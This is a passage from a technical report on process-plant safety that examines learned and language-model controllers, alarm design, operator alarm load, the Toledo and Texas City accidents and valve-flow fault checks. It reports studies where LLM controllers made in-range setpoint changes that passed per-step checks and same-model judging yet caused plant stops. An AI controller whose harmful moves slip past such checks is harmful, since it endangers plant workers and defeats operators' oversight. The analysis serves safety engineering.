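Leaving a quantity out of a controller's inputs can have a similar effect, even without training on a reward. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, had language models supervise the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. Each model received a plant summary that stated the margin to every safety limit but, for the product grade, gave only the setpoint and the measurement, not the difference between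 them. When the required grade changed in one scenario, the main model took no action in any of three runs, and the product settled 13.6 mol% from its target while the plant stayed within every safety limit. Once the summary included the difference, the model corrected the grade to within 0.2 mol% of the target in all three runs.

### Running close to the alarm limits

A reward that penalises a controller only for crossing a limit does not discourage it from operating close to that limit. If the limit is 120 kg/h and the reward rises with feed rate, training pushes the feed towards 120. Because the measurements are noisy, the controller learns to stop a little short so that it rarely incurs the penalty, and it could well settle at 115 kg/h. An operator might have stayed nearer to 100 out of habit or caution, for reasons that nobody wrote down or included in the reward.

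The evidence for this mechanism in process plants is indirect. Evonik describes the commercial incentive to reduce the margin that operators traditionally keep to protect product quality, since keeping it uses extra energy. Its software searches for operating points that better balance quality and energy use, and steam consumption per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications. These margins protect quality, however, and operators at Evonik still make the final decision.

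In Alhazmi's tests, by contrast, the learned controller left more margin below the shutdown limit of 3,000 kPa. When a disturbance threatened to shut the plant down, the main language model kept the peak reactor pressure at 2,774 kPa on average, against 2,797 kPa under a conventional controller tuned for the plant's economics. The tradeoff was that the model ran one of the reactant feeds about 19% lower. So a learned controller does not always use up the margin, and a team has to look at what its objective rewards.

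### False sensor readings

A biased sensor causes errors in a learned controller as easily as in an ordinary control loop, and one false value can shift several of the learned controller's outputs at once.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), a benchmark published in November, simulates a plant that turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. In one scenario, the reactor's pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low. The pressure loop normally holds 3.0 bar, so it would have to raise the true pressure to 4.2 bar to bring the false reading back to normal. The first pressure interlock, an automatic protective function with its own correct measurement, acts at 4.0 bar. With nobody intervening, the plant stopped just over three hours after the fault began, when a different interlock acted on a high liquid level at the bottom of the distillation column.

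In this scenario, a conventional loop acted on the false reading, but a learned controller using the same sensor would receive the same value. Diagnosis is also uncertain. When the plant's monitor first confirmed a fault, a simple diagnostic program ranked a true cause first in 14 of the 20 scenarios, and a small language model did so in 15. Many of the errors involved faults with similar early signs, such as a biased pressure sensor and a restricted vent.

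### Changed behaviour after retraining

Operators learn what a controller normally does, and retraining can change that suddenly. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a design in which this change would be especially hard to see. A neural network calculates a valve opening from the plant's measurements, and an ordinary controller keeps the difference between the actual and calculated openings at zero. Because a network trained on a simulator may perform worse on the real process, the design includes further training on plant data. Afterwards the network may calculate a different opening for the same measurements, but the setpoint is still zero, so the loop shows no error before or after the change, whether the new opening is right or wrong.

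Learned controllers in real plants change. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new version of the controller at ENEOS Materials went into operation in April 2022, after the 35-day trial and a maintenance shutdown. The staff were building another version and planned to return to the existing one if the new one did not work. The plant can also change while the controller stays the same. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after modifications during a shutdown. This suggests the model is robust, but a hazard review still has to establish which version of the controller produced the test results, and on which version of the plant.

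A change much smaller than retraining can reverse an outcome. Alhazmi ran the same language model at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation it does before answering. The disturbance and measurement noise were identical. At high effort, the model correctly identified an imbalance in the reactants and kept the plant running for the full 48 hours. At low effort, it misdiagnosed the problem as a sticking valve, and the plant shut down after 11.6 hours. This was a single pair of runs, so it can't show how often the setting changes the outcome.

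### Why limits on the output make a wrong decision look smoother

Engineers often put a clamp on a learned controller's output to keep it inside a fixed range, and a rate limit to restrict how fast it can change. Both are sensible protection against wild outputs, but neither detects when the controller is steering the process toward the wrong target.

In the example reactor, clamps at 71 °C and 118 kg/h would let the faulty setpoints through. If a rate limit also spread the change over an hour, the temperature would fall by 2 °C and the feed would rise by a little under 4 kg/h every 15 minutes. The unreacted reagent would reach 100 kg after about 100 minutes instead of 70, and would still rise toward 127 kg. The change would also look like a deliberate adjustment, without the sudden step that might have made an operator investigate.

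Training can also make a controller's movements smooth without a separate limit. Brandner and Lucia penalised large steps in the control inputs because smooth movements reduce wear on the valves and pumps. With a controller trained this way, an operator can't rely on jerky movements as a sign of trouble.

Checking each move separately can also miss the combined effect of several moves. In Alhazmi's tests, software checked each proposed setpoint change against limits on its value, its size and the time since the last change, then simulated the next six hours. In one run, the reactor pressure was normal and no limit was near when the model GLM-5.2 mistook a harmless disturbance for a compound fault. It switched on protective loops, cut production and moved setpoints. The software allowed each step, but together the steps drained a vessel, and the plant shut down after 16.5 hours.

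The models often intervened unnecessarily in these tests, but this rarely did harm. Across four model configurations, they intervened in 42 of 60 runs that needed no intervention, and only one of those runs, with GLM-5.2, ended in a shutdown. Of the 156 runs the models supervised, 3 ended in a shutdown, compared with 15 of 39 under the ordinary control loops alone.

### Language-model agents in OperAItor

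A language model that writes setpoints is also a learned controller, although most of its training is on text rather than the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz built OperAItor mainly to compare ways of checking such a model's decisions before they reach the process. The model could change setpoints within permitted ranges, change the feed rate, start standby pumps and request a few auxiliary operations, but it could not bypass the interlocks.

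They tested 20 scenarios with one to three faults, including failed pumps, leaks, lost cooling and biased sensors. Without a language model, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop. The researchers then ran four models with five arrangements for checking their decisions. In one arrangement, the software checked only that a command was valid. The others added a second call to the same model as a judge, a 30-minute simulation of the outcome, a set of fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure, or the rules and a simulation together. They tested GPT-5 nano twice, once with a new decision as often as every five minutes while the fault lasted, and once with decisions only after particular events. This made 500 runs in all, with the following numbers of plant stops out of 20:

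| Model | Validity only | Model as judge | Simulation | Rules and simulation | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 7 |

The models prevented many stops, often by starting a standby pump. No checking method was best for every model, and a second check by the same model sometimes made things worse.

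The individual failures illustrate in-range faults better than the totals do. In one scenario, a drum that collects condensed liquid from the column began to leak at minute 10. GPT-5 nano, with only the validity check, lowered the drum's level setpoint to a value within the permitted range. This made the level loop draw off more liquid while the leak continued. The plant stopped at about minute 23, whereas it ran until minute 46 when no model intervened. To someone watching only that loop, the falling level would have been consistent with the lower setpoint.

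In another scenario, a vent on the reactor gradually lost capacity. The same model repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure setpoint, which upset the balance between the reactor and the column. The drum ran low and the plant stopped, even though the simulator had already removed the original fault. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that keeping setpoints within their permitted ranges does not guarantee that the process stays safe. Giving the models more information did not reliably help. In several extra trials, models kept commanding more flow out of a draining drum even though they had the relevant level readings.

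These results show how such failures happen, but they are a poor guide to how often they happen. Each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once, and the simulator paused its clock while the models worked. The simulated check used an exact copy of the plant, which no real site has. All four models are small.

### Learned controllers in working plants

The most detailed public account of a learned controller in a real plant still comes from ENEOS Materials, where the controller runs a column that purifies butadiene. Yokogawa reports that it keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target. During the 35-day trial in 2022, operators telephoned several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff say the operators are now comfortable with it and can learn from its unusual moves. This is good for daily operation,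 but it also makes operators less likely to phone about a strange valve movement than they were during the trial.

Other sites have given learned controllers more to control. ENEOS (2024), a related company, announced that an AI system had been running a crude oil distillation unit at its Kawasaki refinery since January 2024. The system monitors 24 key operating factors and adjusts 13 valves at once, on a unit with as many as 930 sensors to monitor. ENEOS says the system runs the unit more stably and efficiently than manual operation, but the announcement does not describe any limits on the system's outputs or a fallback.

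At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, engineers introduced several learned controllers in three phases and connected them through the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. Gas Processing News reported in 2025 that, in early results, the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gas, and operators intervened much less often.

Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept at a Borouge petrochemical site in Abu Dhabi, in which AI agents carry out part of the operator's response to abnormal situations. Honeywell expects the system to widen each operator's responsibilities and let less experienced people run plants. Evonik's software, in use at Marl and Antwerp, only shows recommendations on a dashboard.

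No public record exists of a learned controller causing an accident in a process plant, and no one has published a failure rate. The closest available figure comes from Control Global, which reports that Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems. If that means no failures in four years, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75 a year, at 95% confidence. A team would need about 30 failure-free years to support the customary 0.1 a year. The count would also exclude any in-range failure that nobody noticed.

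## Which controller failures set off an alarm

Control room operators usually first notice a failure through an alarm, which is a comparison that the control system repeats every second or so. A controller can fail badly without changing the result of that comparison, so the type of alarm determines which failures operators hear about.

### Five kinds of alarm

An absolute limit alarm compares a reading with a fixed number. The example reactor's high-temperature alarm sounds at 90 °C, whatever the setpoint is. The reactor reaches that temperature just under 12 minutes after the cooling valve closes.

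A deviation alarm compares the reading with the setpoint, so its alarm points move with the setpoint. The OPC Foundation's *5.8.22 Deviation Alarm*, part of a specification for exchanging alarm data between industrial systems, gives an example in which a setpoint of 10 with limits of +2 and −1 produces alarms above 12 and below 9. If the setpoint rises to 11, the alarm points become 13 and 10. On the reactor, a deviation limit of 3 °C would detect the closed valve at 83 °C, in under 4 minutes.

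A rate-of-change alarm sounds when a reading changes faster than a set rate. With a limit of 20 °C an hour, it would detect the closed valve within a minute or two, but it would not sound for a climb of 15 °C an hour, which takes the reactor to 90 °C in 40 minutes.

A bad-signal alarm indicates a problem with the instrument rather than the process. Many transmitters send a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, so the zero current from a broken wire differs from any genuine reading. Newer instruments also test their own electronics, and IEC's *OPC Unified Architecture* (2020) added an alarm type for the results.

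An output-saturation alarm sounds when a controller's output has stayed at 0% or 100% for longer than a set time. The controller then can't correct any further, because either the equipment has failed or the disturbance is too large.

A noisy reading close to a limit can set off the same alarm repeatedly. Engineers prevent this with a deadband, the margin by which the reading must move back inside the limit before the alarm clears. With a deadband of 1 °C, the reactor's 90 °C alarm clears at 89 °C. They can also delay the alarm until the reading has stayed beyond the limit for, say, two minutes, but the operator then has two minutes less to respond.

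The table below applies the five types to six failures of the reactor's temperature control. It assumes that all the alarms use the loop's own sensor.

| Failure | Absolute limit | Deviation | Rate of change | Bad signal | Output saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor signal lost | Only if the display falls to a false low value | Same | Same | Yes | If the controller acts on the false value |
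| Sensor stuck at 79 °C | No | No | No | No | Yes, once the cooling valve is fully closed |
| Sensor drifts slowly | No | No | No | No | Only if the valve runs out of travel |
| Cooling valve stuck shut | In under 12 minutes | In under 4 minutes | Almost at once | No | Yes, as the controller calls for full cooling |
| Controller output frozen | After a large disturbance | After a smaller one | After a sudden one | No | No |
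| Learned controller lowers the setpoint to 72 °C | No | Briefly, if the change is sudden | Briefly, if the change is sudden | No | Briefly, if the change is sudden |

The saturation alarm is worth having because it is the only alarm that detects a stuck sensor. It sounds only after the vessel has been warming for a while, so a second sensor is still much better. A drifting sensor is harder to detect because the controller holds the false reading at its setpoint and the valve settles at only a slightly different opening.

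### When the controller writes the setpoint

The last row of the table is the in-range failure described earlier, which crosses no absolute limit. A deviation alarm would also miss it, even though the temperature is 8 °C from where it should be. The alarm subtracts the current setpoint from the reading, and the controller has overwritten the original setpoint of 80 °C, the only record of the right temperature, with 72 °C. The ordinary loop follows its setpoint exactly, so the difference is 80 − 80 = 0 before the fault and 72 − 72 = 0 afterwards.

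The alarm is silent only once the temperature has caught up with the setpoint. If the setpoint drops in a single step, the reading is 8 °C too high and the alarm sounds. At full cooling capacity, the vessel cools at 50 °C an hour or more, so the alarm clears within six minutes. Operators see the same short alarm after every large, legitimate setpoint change. If the controller spreads the change over an hour, the reading should trail the setpoint by much less than 3 °C, and no alarm sounds.

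The OPC Foundation's specification allows for setpoints that an algorithm adjusts. It includes an optional field for the base setpoint, usually the value engineers originally configured, so that they can discard the algorithm's changes. An alarm that compared the reading with this base value would sound, because the difference is −8 °C. It would also sound after every deliberate setpoint change of more than 3 °C, and companies install learned controllers to adjust setpoints.

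A wider band around the base values is a workable compromise. Suppose the reactor's alarms allow deviations of 5 °C from 80 °C and 10 kg/h from 100 kg/h. The worst steady state without an alarm is then 75 °C and 110 kg/h, at which the unreacted reagent settles at about 90 kg. That is below the 100 kg at which a return to 80 °C would need all of the cooling. The band works here because someone calculated how much unreacted reagent would build up. A team that chose its band from the range of past readings would not necessarily get a similar width.

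### Alarm coverage

Alarm coverage is the share of dangerous failures that set off an alarm while there is still time to act:

alarm coverage = dangerous failures that alarm in time ÷ all dangerous failures

Suppose an ordinary temperature loop has 100 dangerous failures, in invented proportions: 30 lost signals, 45 stuck valves and frozen outputs, and 25 sensors that stick or drift within the normal range. Limit, deviation and bad-signal alarms catch the first two groups, or 75 failures. If 5 of those alarms come too late for anyone to respond, the coverage is 70%, and even an operator who answers every alarm perfectly will fail to stop the other 30 failures.

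Now a learned controller starts writing the setpoint and, over the same period, sends 40 dangerous values without setting off a lasting alarm. The old alarms work as well as before, but coverage falls to 70 out of 140, or 50%.

A site that estimates coverage from its own records will probably overestimate it, because failures that set off no alarm are the most likely to go unrecorded.

### How many alarms an operator can answer

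Adding alarms in software raises coverage at little cost, but each alarm takes some of the operator's time. The usual benchmarks come from ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm management; IEC 62682, its international counterpart, which uses largely the same measures; and EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. CENELEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2023) adopts the current edition of IEC 62682 for European countries.

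Emerson, which makes control systems, lists the targets that companies typically report against and notes that many come straight from EEMUA 191:

| Measure, per operator | Target | Action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1–2 | More than 3 |
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Time in flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |

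An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example and treats the flood as over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

The target of 288 alarms a day per operator is 12 an hour. If a learned controller made one large setpoint change every ten minutes, and each change briefly set off a deviation alarm, that loop alone would produce six alarms an hour, half the target. Engineers would soon add a delay or widen the alarm limits, and the brief alarm in the last row of the failure table would no longer sound.

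These figures became accepted practice before anyone had tested them much. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, commissioned Louisiana State University to test them, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*. In the resulting experiment, described in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010), 39 volunteers, all engineering and construction management students, each ran ten scenarios on a pipeline simulator. Alarms arrived at one, two, five, ten or twenty per ten minutes. The screen listed alarms by time in half of the scenarios and grouped them by priority in the other half.

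Response times were the same at every rate up to ten alarms per ten minutes but significantly longer at twenty, and Uhack describes a severe drop in performance. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* reports a benefit of about 40% from grouping alarms on the display at the highest rate, and adds that operators often say they prefer the list ordered by time. A journal article of the same title (2015) recommends grouped displays and no more than one alarm a minute.

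Those runs lasted only ten minutes, so the researchers tried longer ones with professionals. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* describes six one-hour scenarios run with 25 pipeline and refinery operators, at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator* reports that response times rose slightly over that range and that alarms began to queue up badly only at 30. On this evidence, the limit of ten is cautious for an experienced operator with a good display.

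It may be less cautious in a real plant. The participants in these experiments were there to answer alarms, while a working operator is also trying to find out why the alarms are sounding. Chemical Engineering magazine considers ten alarms in ten minutes manageable only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple, such as one that calls for starting a spare pump. It also says that rates in the hundreds, lasting for hours, are common.

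Monthly averages can hide such hours. The CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) points out that 1% of a month is about 7.2 hours. A plant can therefore meet the ISA-18.2 target while one operator spends almost an entire shift in an alarm flood. For the period after an upset, EEMUA 191 describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as "hard to cope with" and predicts that operators will abandon the alarm system above 100.

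### The Toledo refinery, 19 and 20 September 2022

The Toledo refinery's alarm system seemed to be working well for much of 2022. In January, the console for the crude oil unit and neighbouring units averaged 4.85 alarms an hour, under the target of 12, but on 20 September it averaged 254.5.

The trouble began the evening before in a drum that collects condensed liquid from the top of the crude oil distillation tower. Water settles at the bottom of the drum, and naphtha, a light and highly flammable liquid, floats on it and leaves through a standpipe. At about 7:10 p.m., an operator partly closed the water outlet to send more water to another unit, and the water level rose for hours. The level alarm sounded at 10:40 p.m., when the level reached 60%, and an operator acknowledged it.

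At 11:45 p.m. the reading levelled off at 69% because water had reached the top of the standpipe and the surplus was spilling into the naphtha. The old instrument would have read 100% at that point, but the refinery had replaced it during a maintenance shutdown that summer, and the new one had a different calibration. The refinery had told operators about the new instrument but not about this unintended effect. To anyone who knew the old instrument, 69% looked like a steady level with plenty of room above it.

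This failure counts as covered under the definition above because the alarm came 65 minutes before the overflow. An operator who believed the drum overflowed at 100% had little reason to hurry.

The water passed into the coker gas plant, a neighbouring unit, and disturbed a tower there. Surges of liquid then raised the pressure in a set of heat exchangers. Relief valves opened, and one opened and closed so violently that it shook a small drain connection off the pipe at 8:12 a.m. About 29 tonnes of naphtha escaped without catching fire. The refinery shut down the unit that processed the naphtha and bypassed the gas plant, but kept the crude oil unit running.

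From then on, naphtha from the crude tower could flow only through a storage line that was too small for it during upsets. The valve on that line was fully open from 1:37 p.m., and its flow meter read the top of its range for much of the next two hours. The high-pressure alarm on the crude tower stayed active for about eight hours. Managers and engineers met in the afternoon and considered shutting the unit down or circulating its contents without new feed, but decided against both. The CSB found no evidence that the steps they agreed on were communicated to the night shift.

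Shortly after the night shift took over, an operator stopped the flow of light crude oil, which had made up about a third of the feed, to reduce the amount of naphtha. The sudden change upset the tower instead. The level in the overhead drum jumped from 65% to 89% in less than two minutes. At 5:41 p.m. the board operators opened a valve to the bypassed gas plant to store the naphtha there. They did not know the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the gas plant's tower.

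Two high-level alarms on that tower sounded at 5:53 p.m. At 6:06 an operator shelved them, temporarily removing them from the active alarm list. Three minutes later, naphtha began to overflow from the tower through the open bypass line into the fuel gas mix drum, which supplies the refinery's furnaces and boilers and normally contains only gas.

The operators had 16 minutes between the tower's alarms and the overflow, which meets the published minimums for response time, and they needed only to close a valve from the console. But they were filling the tower on purpose, so a high-level alarm probably seemed normal. Crediting their response as a safeguard would also break the rule that the person responding must be independent of the cause.

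### A full drum that read 67 percent

The mix drum had two level gauges. One used radar to find the surface of the liquid. The other measured the difference in pressure between two heights, which depends on the liquid's density as well as its depth. Technicians had calibrated this gauge for a solution of amine in water, the liquid that usually collected in the drum, with a density 0.998 times that of water. The naphtha's relative density was about 0.67. When naphtha filled the whole measured span, the gauge therefore showed

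0.67 ÷ 0.998 ≈ 67%

and the reading stayed there while the drum overflowed. It never reached the gauge's high-high alarm, the second and more urgent of its two level alarms. No amount of additional naphtha could have set that alarm off.

The radar gauge worked. Both gauges gave a first high-level alarm at 6:10 p.m., and the radar gauge's high-high alarm followed at 6:15. About a minute later, a board operator radioed the field. The console received 55 alarms between 6:10 and 6:17, and one operator told investigators he had felt "very overwhelmed". By 6:20, smoke from a furnace showed that liquid had already reached it, so operators had at most ten minutes to respond after the drum's first alarms.

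The board operator told the crew outside to drain the drum as fast as they could. More than 18,700 barrels a day were flowing in, and the closed drain line to the flare system could carry only about 9,800. Stopping the inflow was the only effective response, but nobody in the control room had worked out where the liquid was coming from. The crew outside thought it was amine solution.

At about 6:32 p.m. two of them, brothers, opened small valves that released liquid to the ground. One valve was on the pressure gauge, whose reading fell at once from 67% to zero. A board operator announced over the radio that the level instrument might have broken, but the drum was still full. A nearby gas detector had already passed its alarm point, but a configuration error had disabled the control room alarm, leaving only the numerical reading. The brothers then opened a larger maintenance valve, and the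 vapour ignited at 6:46. The board operators closed the naphtha valve to the gas plant at 7:04.

The console had recorded 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours, about one every 12 seconds. In the two hours before the fire, the rate varied between 24 and 281 alarms per ten minutes, compared with a maximum of 30 in the Louisiana experiments.

One of the alarms, for high flow from the gas plant to the mix drum, pointed to the source. It was the most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes and once sounded 22 times in a minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone acted on it. Six alarms accounted for nearly half of the 765 in that period, so deadbands and delays could have removed a large share of the nuisance alarms. It is harder to say whether the operators would then have understood the flow alarm.

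### Reliance on people in the Toledo hazard reviews

The refinery had reviewed these units repeatedly between 2014 and 2020. An early design for the gas plant included a function to close the naphtha valve automatically when the tower level was high. The team deleted this function during a LOPA in September 2016. According to the project notes, the scenario needed only a relief valve, and automatic closure was "good design, not IPL".

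A 2019 review of the crude oil unit considered a high level in the mix drum, but only of amine solution, which does not burn. The review relied on operators noticing the problem, judging it "reasonable to expect that the situation will be detected before the hazard is manifested". The refinery had no procedure for a high level in the drum, so operators had to improvise even if they detected it promptly.

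In November 2019, eight months after that review, naphtha flowed into the drum by the same route. Operators stopped the flow before it reached the furnaces. The incident report recorded that the radar gauge showed 100% while the pressure gauge stayed at about 65%, but the investigation led only to measures against a blockage elsewhere in the gas plant. When a team reviewed the gas plant again in February 2020, it did not consider the incident, because the crude oil unit's review covered the drum.

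The 2020 review did recognise that the tower could overflow into the drum and the furnaces. It listed three kinds of safeguard:

- The tower's relief valves, which protect against high pressure but do nothing to stop an overflow.
- Safety instrumented systems on the furnaces, which can act only after liquid has entered the fuel gas pipes.
- Operators responding to the tower's level and pressure alarms.

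Only the operators could have prevented the overflow. After the accident, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, also cited the company because a high-level switch credited in the drum's hazard reviews was not available.

### Changes after the accident

The new owner installed an automatic drain on the mix drum, limited the naphtha valve to 41% open, or about 10,000 barrels a day, and reviewed its alarms. In December 2024 the CSB accepted the changes, which include daily analysis of alarm floods and a system for tracking consoles that exceed a set number of alarms in ten minutes. ISA-18.2 still lacked targets for a single alarm flood, but the CSB recorded in May 2025 that ISA planned to add them.

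The refinery also added a deviation alarm to the drum, which sounds when the two gauges differ by more than 10 percentage points. The OPC Foundation also describes comparing gauges this way. The gauges agree when the drum holds amine solution, but the pressure gauge reads about a third too low when it holds naphtha, so the difference passes 10 points once the true level exceeds about 30%. In the accident, naphtha filled the measured span in roughly seven minutes, so this alarm would have sounded at about 6:11 p.m. That is a minute after the first high-level alarms, but it would have indicated that the liquid was probably flammable.

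Changing a controller's setpoint cannot silence this alarm, because neither gauge reading depends on the setpoint. But the same arrangement would not detect the wrong setpoint in the example reactor, because two accurate thermometers would both show 72 °C.

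## What trends and comparisons of valve position with flow reveal

When no alarm sounds, an operator has to rely on trends and on readings that contradict each other. A contradiction between a valve's position and the flow through it is simple enough to calculate.

### The valve equation

The flow of a liquid through a control valve follows

flow = valve coefficient × opening function × √(pressure drop ÷ relative density)

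The valve coefficient is the flow of water, in cubic metres per hour, through the fully open valve at a pressure drop of 1 bar. The opening function runs from 0 for a shut valve to 1 for a fully open one. In a linear valve it equals the position, so a valve that is 40% open has an opening function of 0.4. Relative density is the density of the liquid divided by that of water.

A linear valve with a flow coefficient of 25, carrying water at a pressure drop of 1 bar, passes 25 × 0.4 × √1 = 10 m³/h at 40% open and 15 m³/h at 60%. If the controller commands 60% but the flow reading stays at 10 m³/h, something is probably stuck.

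It could be the valve or the flowmeter. It could also be neither, because the same valve at 60% passes only 10 m³/h if the pressure drop across it falls to 0.44 bar. A weak pump or a partial blockage elsewhere in the line could do that. A sensor on the valve stem, which measures where the valve really is, narrows the possibilities:

| Command | Stem position | Flow reading | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
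| 60% | 60% | 15 m³/h | Healthy |
| 60% | 40% | 10 m³/h | Valve stuck |
| 60% | 60% | 10 m³/h | Flowmeter stuck, line partly blocked or pump pressure low |
| 40%, though the process needs 60% | 40% | 10 m³/h | Healthy valve, wrong command |

In the last row, the controller has set the valve to the wrong opening. The equation predicts 10 m³/h and the flowmeter shows 10 m³/h, so the check finds no discrepancy. The comparison tests only whether the valve carried out the command, not whether the command was right. Better instruments would not help, since they would only confirm more precisely that the valve is at 40%.

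Operators who compare valve position with flow by eye also need to know the valve type. In the common equal-percentage design, each equal step of opening multiplies the flow by the same factor. If such a valve has a typical range of 50 to 1, moving it from 40% to 60% open raises the flow from 10 to about 22 m³/h. Few people could say from memory whether 18 m³/h at 60% is a fault. Operators don't need to know the valve type to recognize that a large flow through a shut valve is a contradiction.

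### Automating the check at Loughborough

Lees's doctoral students at Loughborough University of Technology researched the computer checks that he mentioned in the 1970s. In *Malfunction of Process Instruments and Its Detection Using a Process Control Computer*, Anyakora (1971) set out to define what operators do, so that a computer could take over some of it. He concluded that operators do much of the work of detecting faulty instruments.

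Anyakora based fault detection on comparison. A computer could compare a reading with the ends of its scale, its own past values, a duplicate instrument, a different instrument or the position of a valve. One of his methods, which needed no second instrument, tracked the standard deviation of a thermocouple's signal around a running mean. It was effective when he tested it on live signals. A healthy reading always fluctuates slightly, so a change in the fluctuation can reveal a fault while the average still looks normal.

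*The Detection of Malfunction Using a Process Computer* (Bellingham, 1975) describes a working program that compared valve position with flow. In a flow loop, the flowmeter reading and the valve position both indicate the flow. The program combined them into a best estimate of the flow, then calculated the residuals, the differences between the measurements and the values implied by the estimate. A lasting change in the residuals indicated a fault. The method needed no additional instruments and little computing, and it could run while the computer was controlling the loop.

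He tested it extensively on a laboratory rig, with linear and equal-percentage valves, and to a limited extent on industrial loops. The faults he considered included two instrument errors that are easy to confuse. A zero error adds the same amount to every reading, while a range error multiplies every reading by the same factor. On the linear valve above, at 40% open, a zero error of 1 m³/h and a range error of 10% both give a reading of 11 m³/h. At 60% open, they give 16 and 16.5 m³/h. The valve therefore has to move before anyone can tell the two errors apart, and in a plant that runs steadily it may not move much for days.

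A controller hides this kind of error, just as it hides drift in a temperature sensor. Suppose it is holding the flow at 10 m³/h and the flowmeter begins to read 10% high. The controller closes the valve until the reading returns to 10 m³/h, by which point the true flow is 9.1 m³/h and the valve has moved from 40% to 36.4% open. The flow trend shows a small bump at most. The only lasting sign is the change in valve position, and to notice it an operator would have to remember where the valve was the day before.

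The technique assumes that the relation between flow and pressure drop stays fairly constant, which is the main limit on its use. If the pressure drop falls by 19%, the flow at a given valve position falls by 10%. To avoid false alarms from such changes, a site might accept a mismatch of up to 10%, but it would then also miss flowmeter errors of up to 10%.

Bellingham extended the idea to other kinds of loop with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the next reading from a model of the process and corrects itself when the reading arrives. This version assumes that outside disturbances are roughly constant or measured. It detected faults on a laboratory tank with level control and gave some help in diagnosing them. The part that adapted the filter to an uncertain process failed when measurement noise was small, as it is with good instruments.

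### Why sticking valves stay in service

A permanently stuck valve soon draws attention, but one that sticks and then slips is a lesser fault and can last much longer.

Suppose the linear valve sticks at 44%, where it passes 11 m³/h, and the setpoint is 12 m³/h. A PID controller adds up the error over time, so its command keeps rising. When the command reaches 52%, the force overcomes the friction and the valve jumps, raising the flow to 13 m³/h. The flow is then too high, so the command falls until the valve slips back to 44%. The flow keeps alternating between 11 and 13 m³/h without settling at 12. On a trend display, the flow looks almost like a square wave and the command like a triangular one.

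No alarm sounds, and the average flow is exactly right. Many operators who see such a wave assume that the controller is badly tuned and make it respond more gently, which doesn't free the valve. If the command moves half as fast, it takes twice as long to cross the same 8 percentage points, so the wave becomes slower and easier to overlook. This is one reason many control loops in working plants increase the variation they are meant to reduce.

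The operators in this case notice the trend but misread it. Crediting "operator notices" on a worksheet as a safeguard against a sticking valve assumes that someone will see the wave, recognise it as a valve problem and ask for a repair.

Plant records can reveal some of these faults later. Downes and Goteti (2018), in *Using Process Historian Data to Understand and Assure Barriers*, searched the stored readings of two Honeywell chemical units. One method was to time how long a shutoff valve took to move between open and closed. A travel time that grows from one operation to the next may be an early sign of sticking, before the valve fails to close. They also describe two redundant instruments, one of which had essentially frozen at a reading of 200. The fault is clear when a computer plots the two together.

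Downes and Goteti surveyed ten similar pressure loops on distillation columns and found one fault in three and a half years, probably from an installation error shortly after startup. That is one fault in 35 loop-years, or 0.029 a year. They call this about ten times better than the rate that LOPA teams assume for such cases, though it is only three and a half times better than the customary 0.1. They also say the sample is too small to justify changing the assumption. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 0.14 a year. Such a search can also miss a loop that has been holding a wrong setpoint, because its record looks normal.

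### Texas City, 23 March 2005

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured 180, is the best-documented case of an operator watching a dangerous trend and judging it normal. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators were starting up a 170-foot (52-metre) distillation tower whose level transmitter measured only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet.

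The night shift had filled the tower to a reading of 99%. The startup procedure called for 50%, but the level had typically dropped a lot in earlier startups, so operators kept it high to avoid losing flow to the furnace. At 9:51 a.m. the day shift resumed feeding the tower. The control board operator saw a reading of 97%. He had closed the valve that lets liquid out of the bottom of the tower because he believed he had been told not to send that liquid to storage.

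For the next three hours the tower filled while the reading fell:

| Time | Level reading | Height shown | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The transmitter was wrongly calibrated. The most likely reason its reading fell steadily is that, once submerged, it responded to the density of the liquid, which dropped as the tower warmed. A gauge that stopped at 67% in the Toledo accident had a similar weakness.

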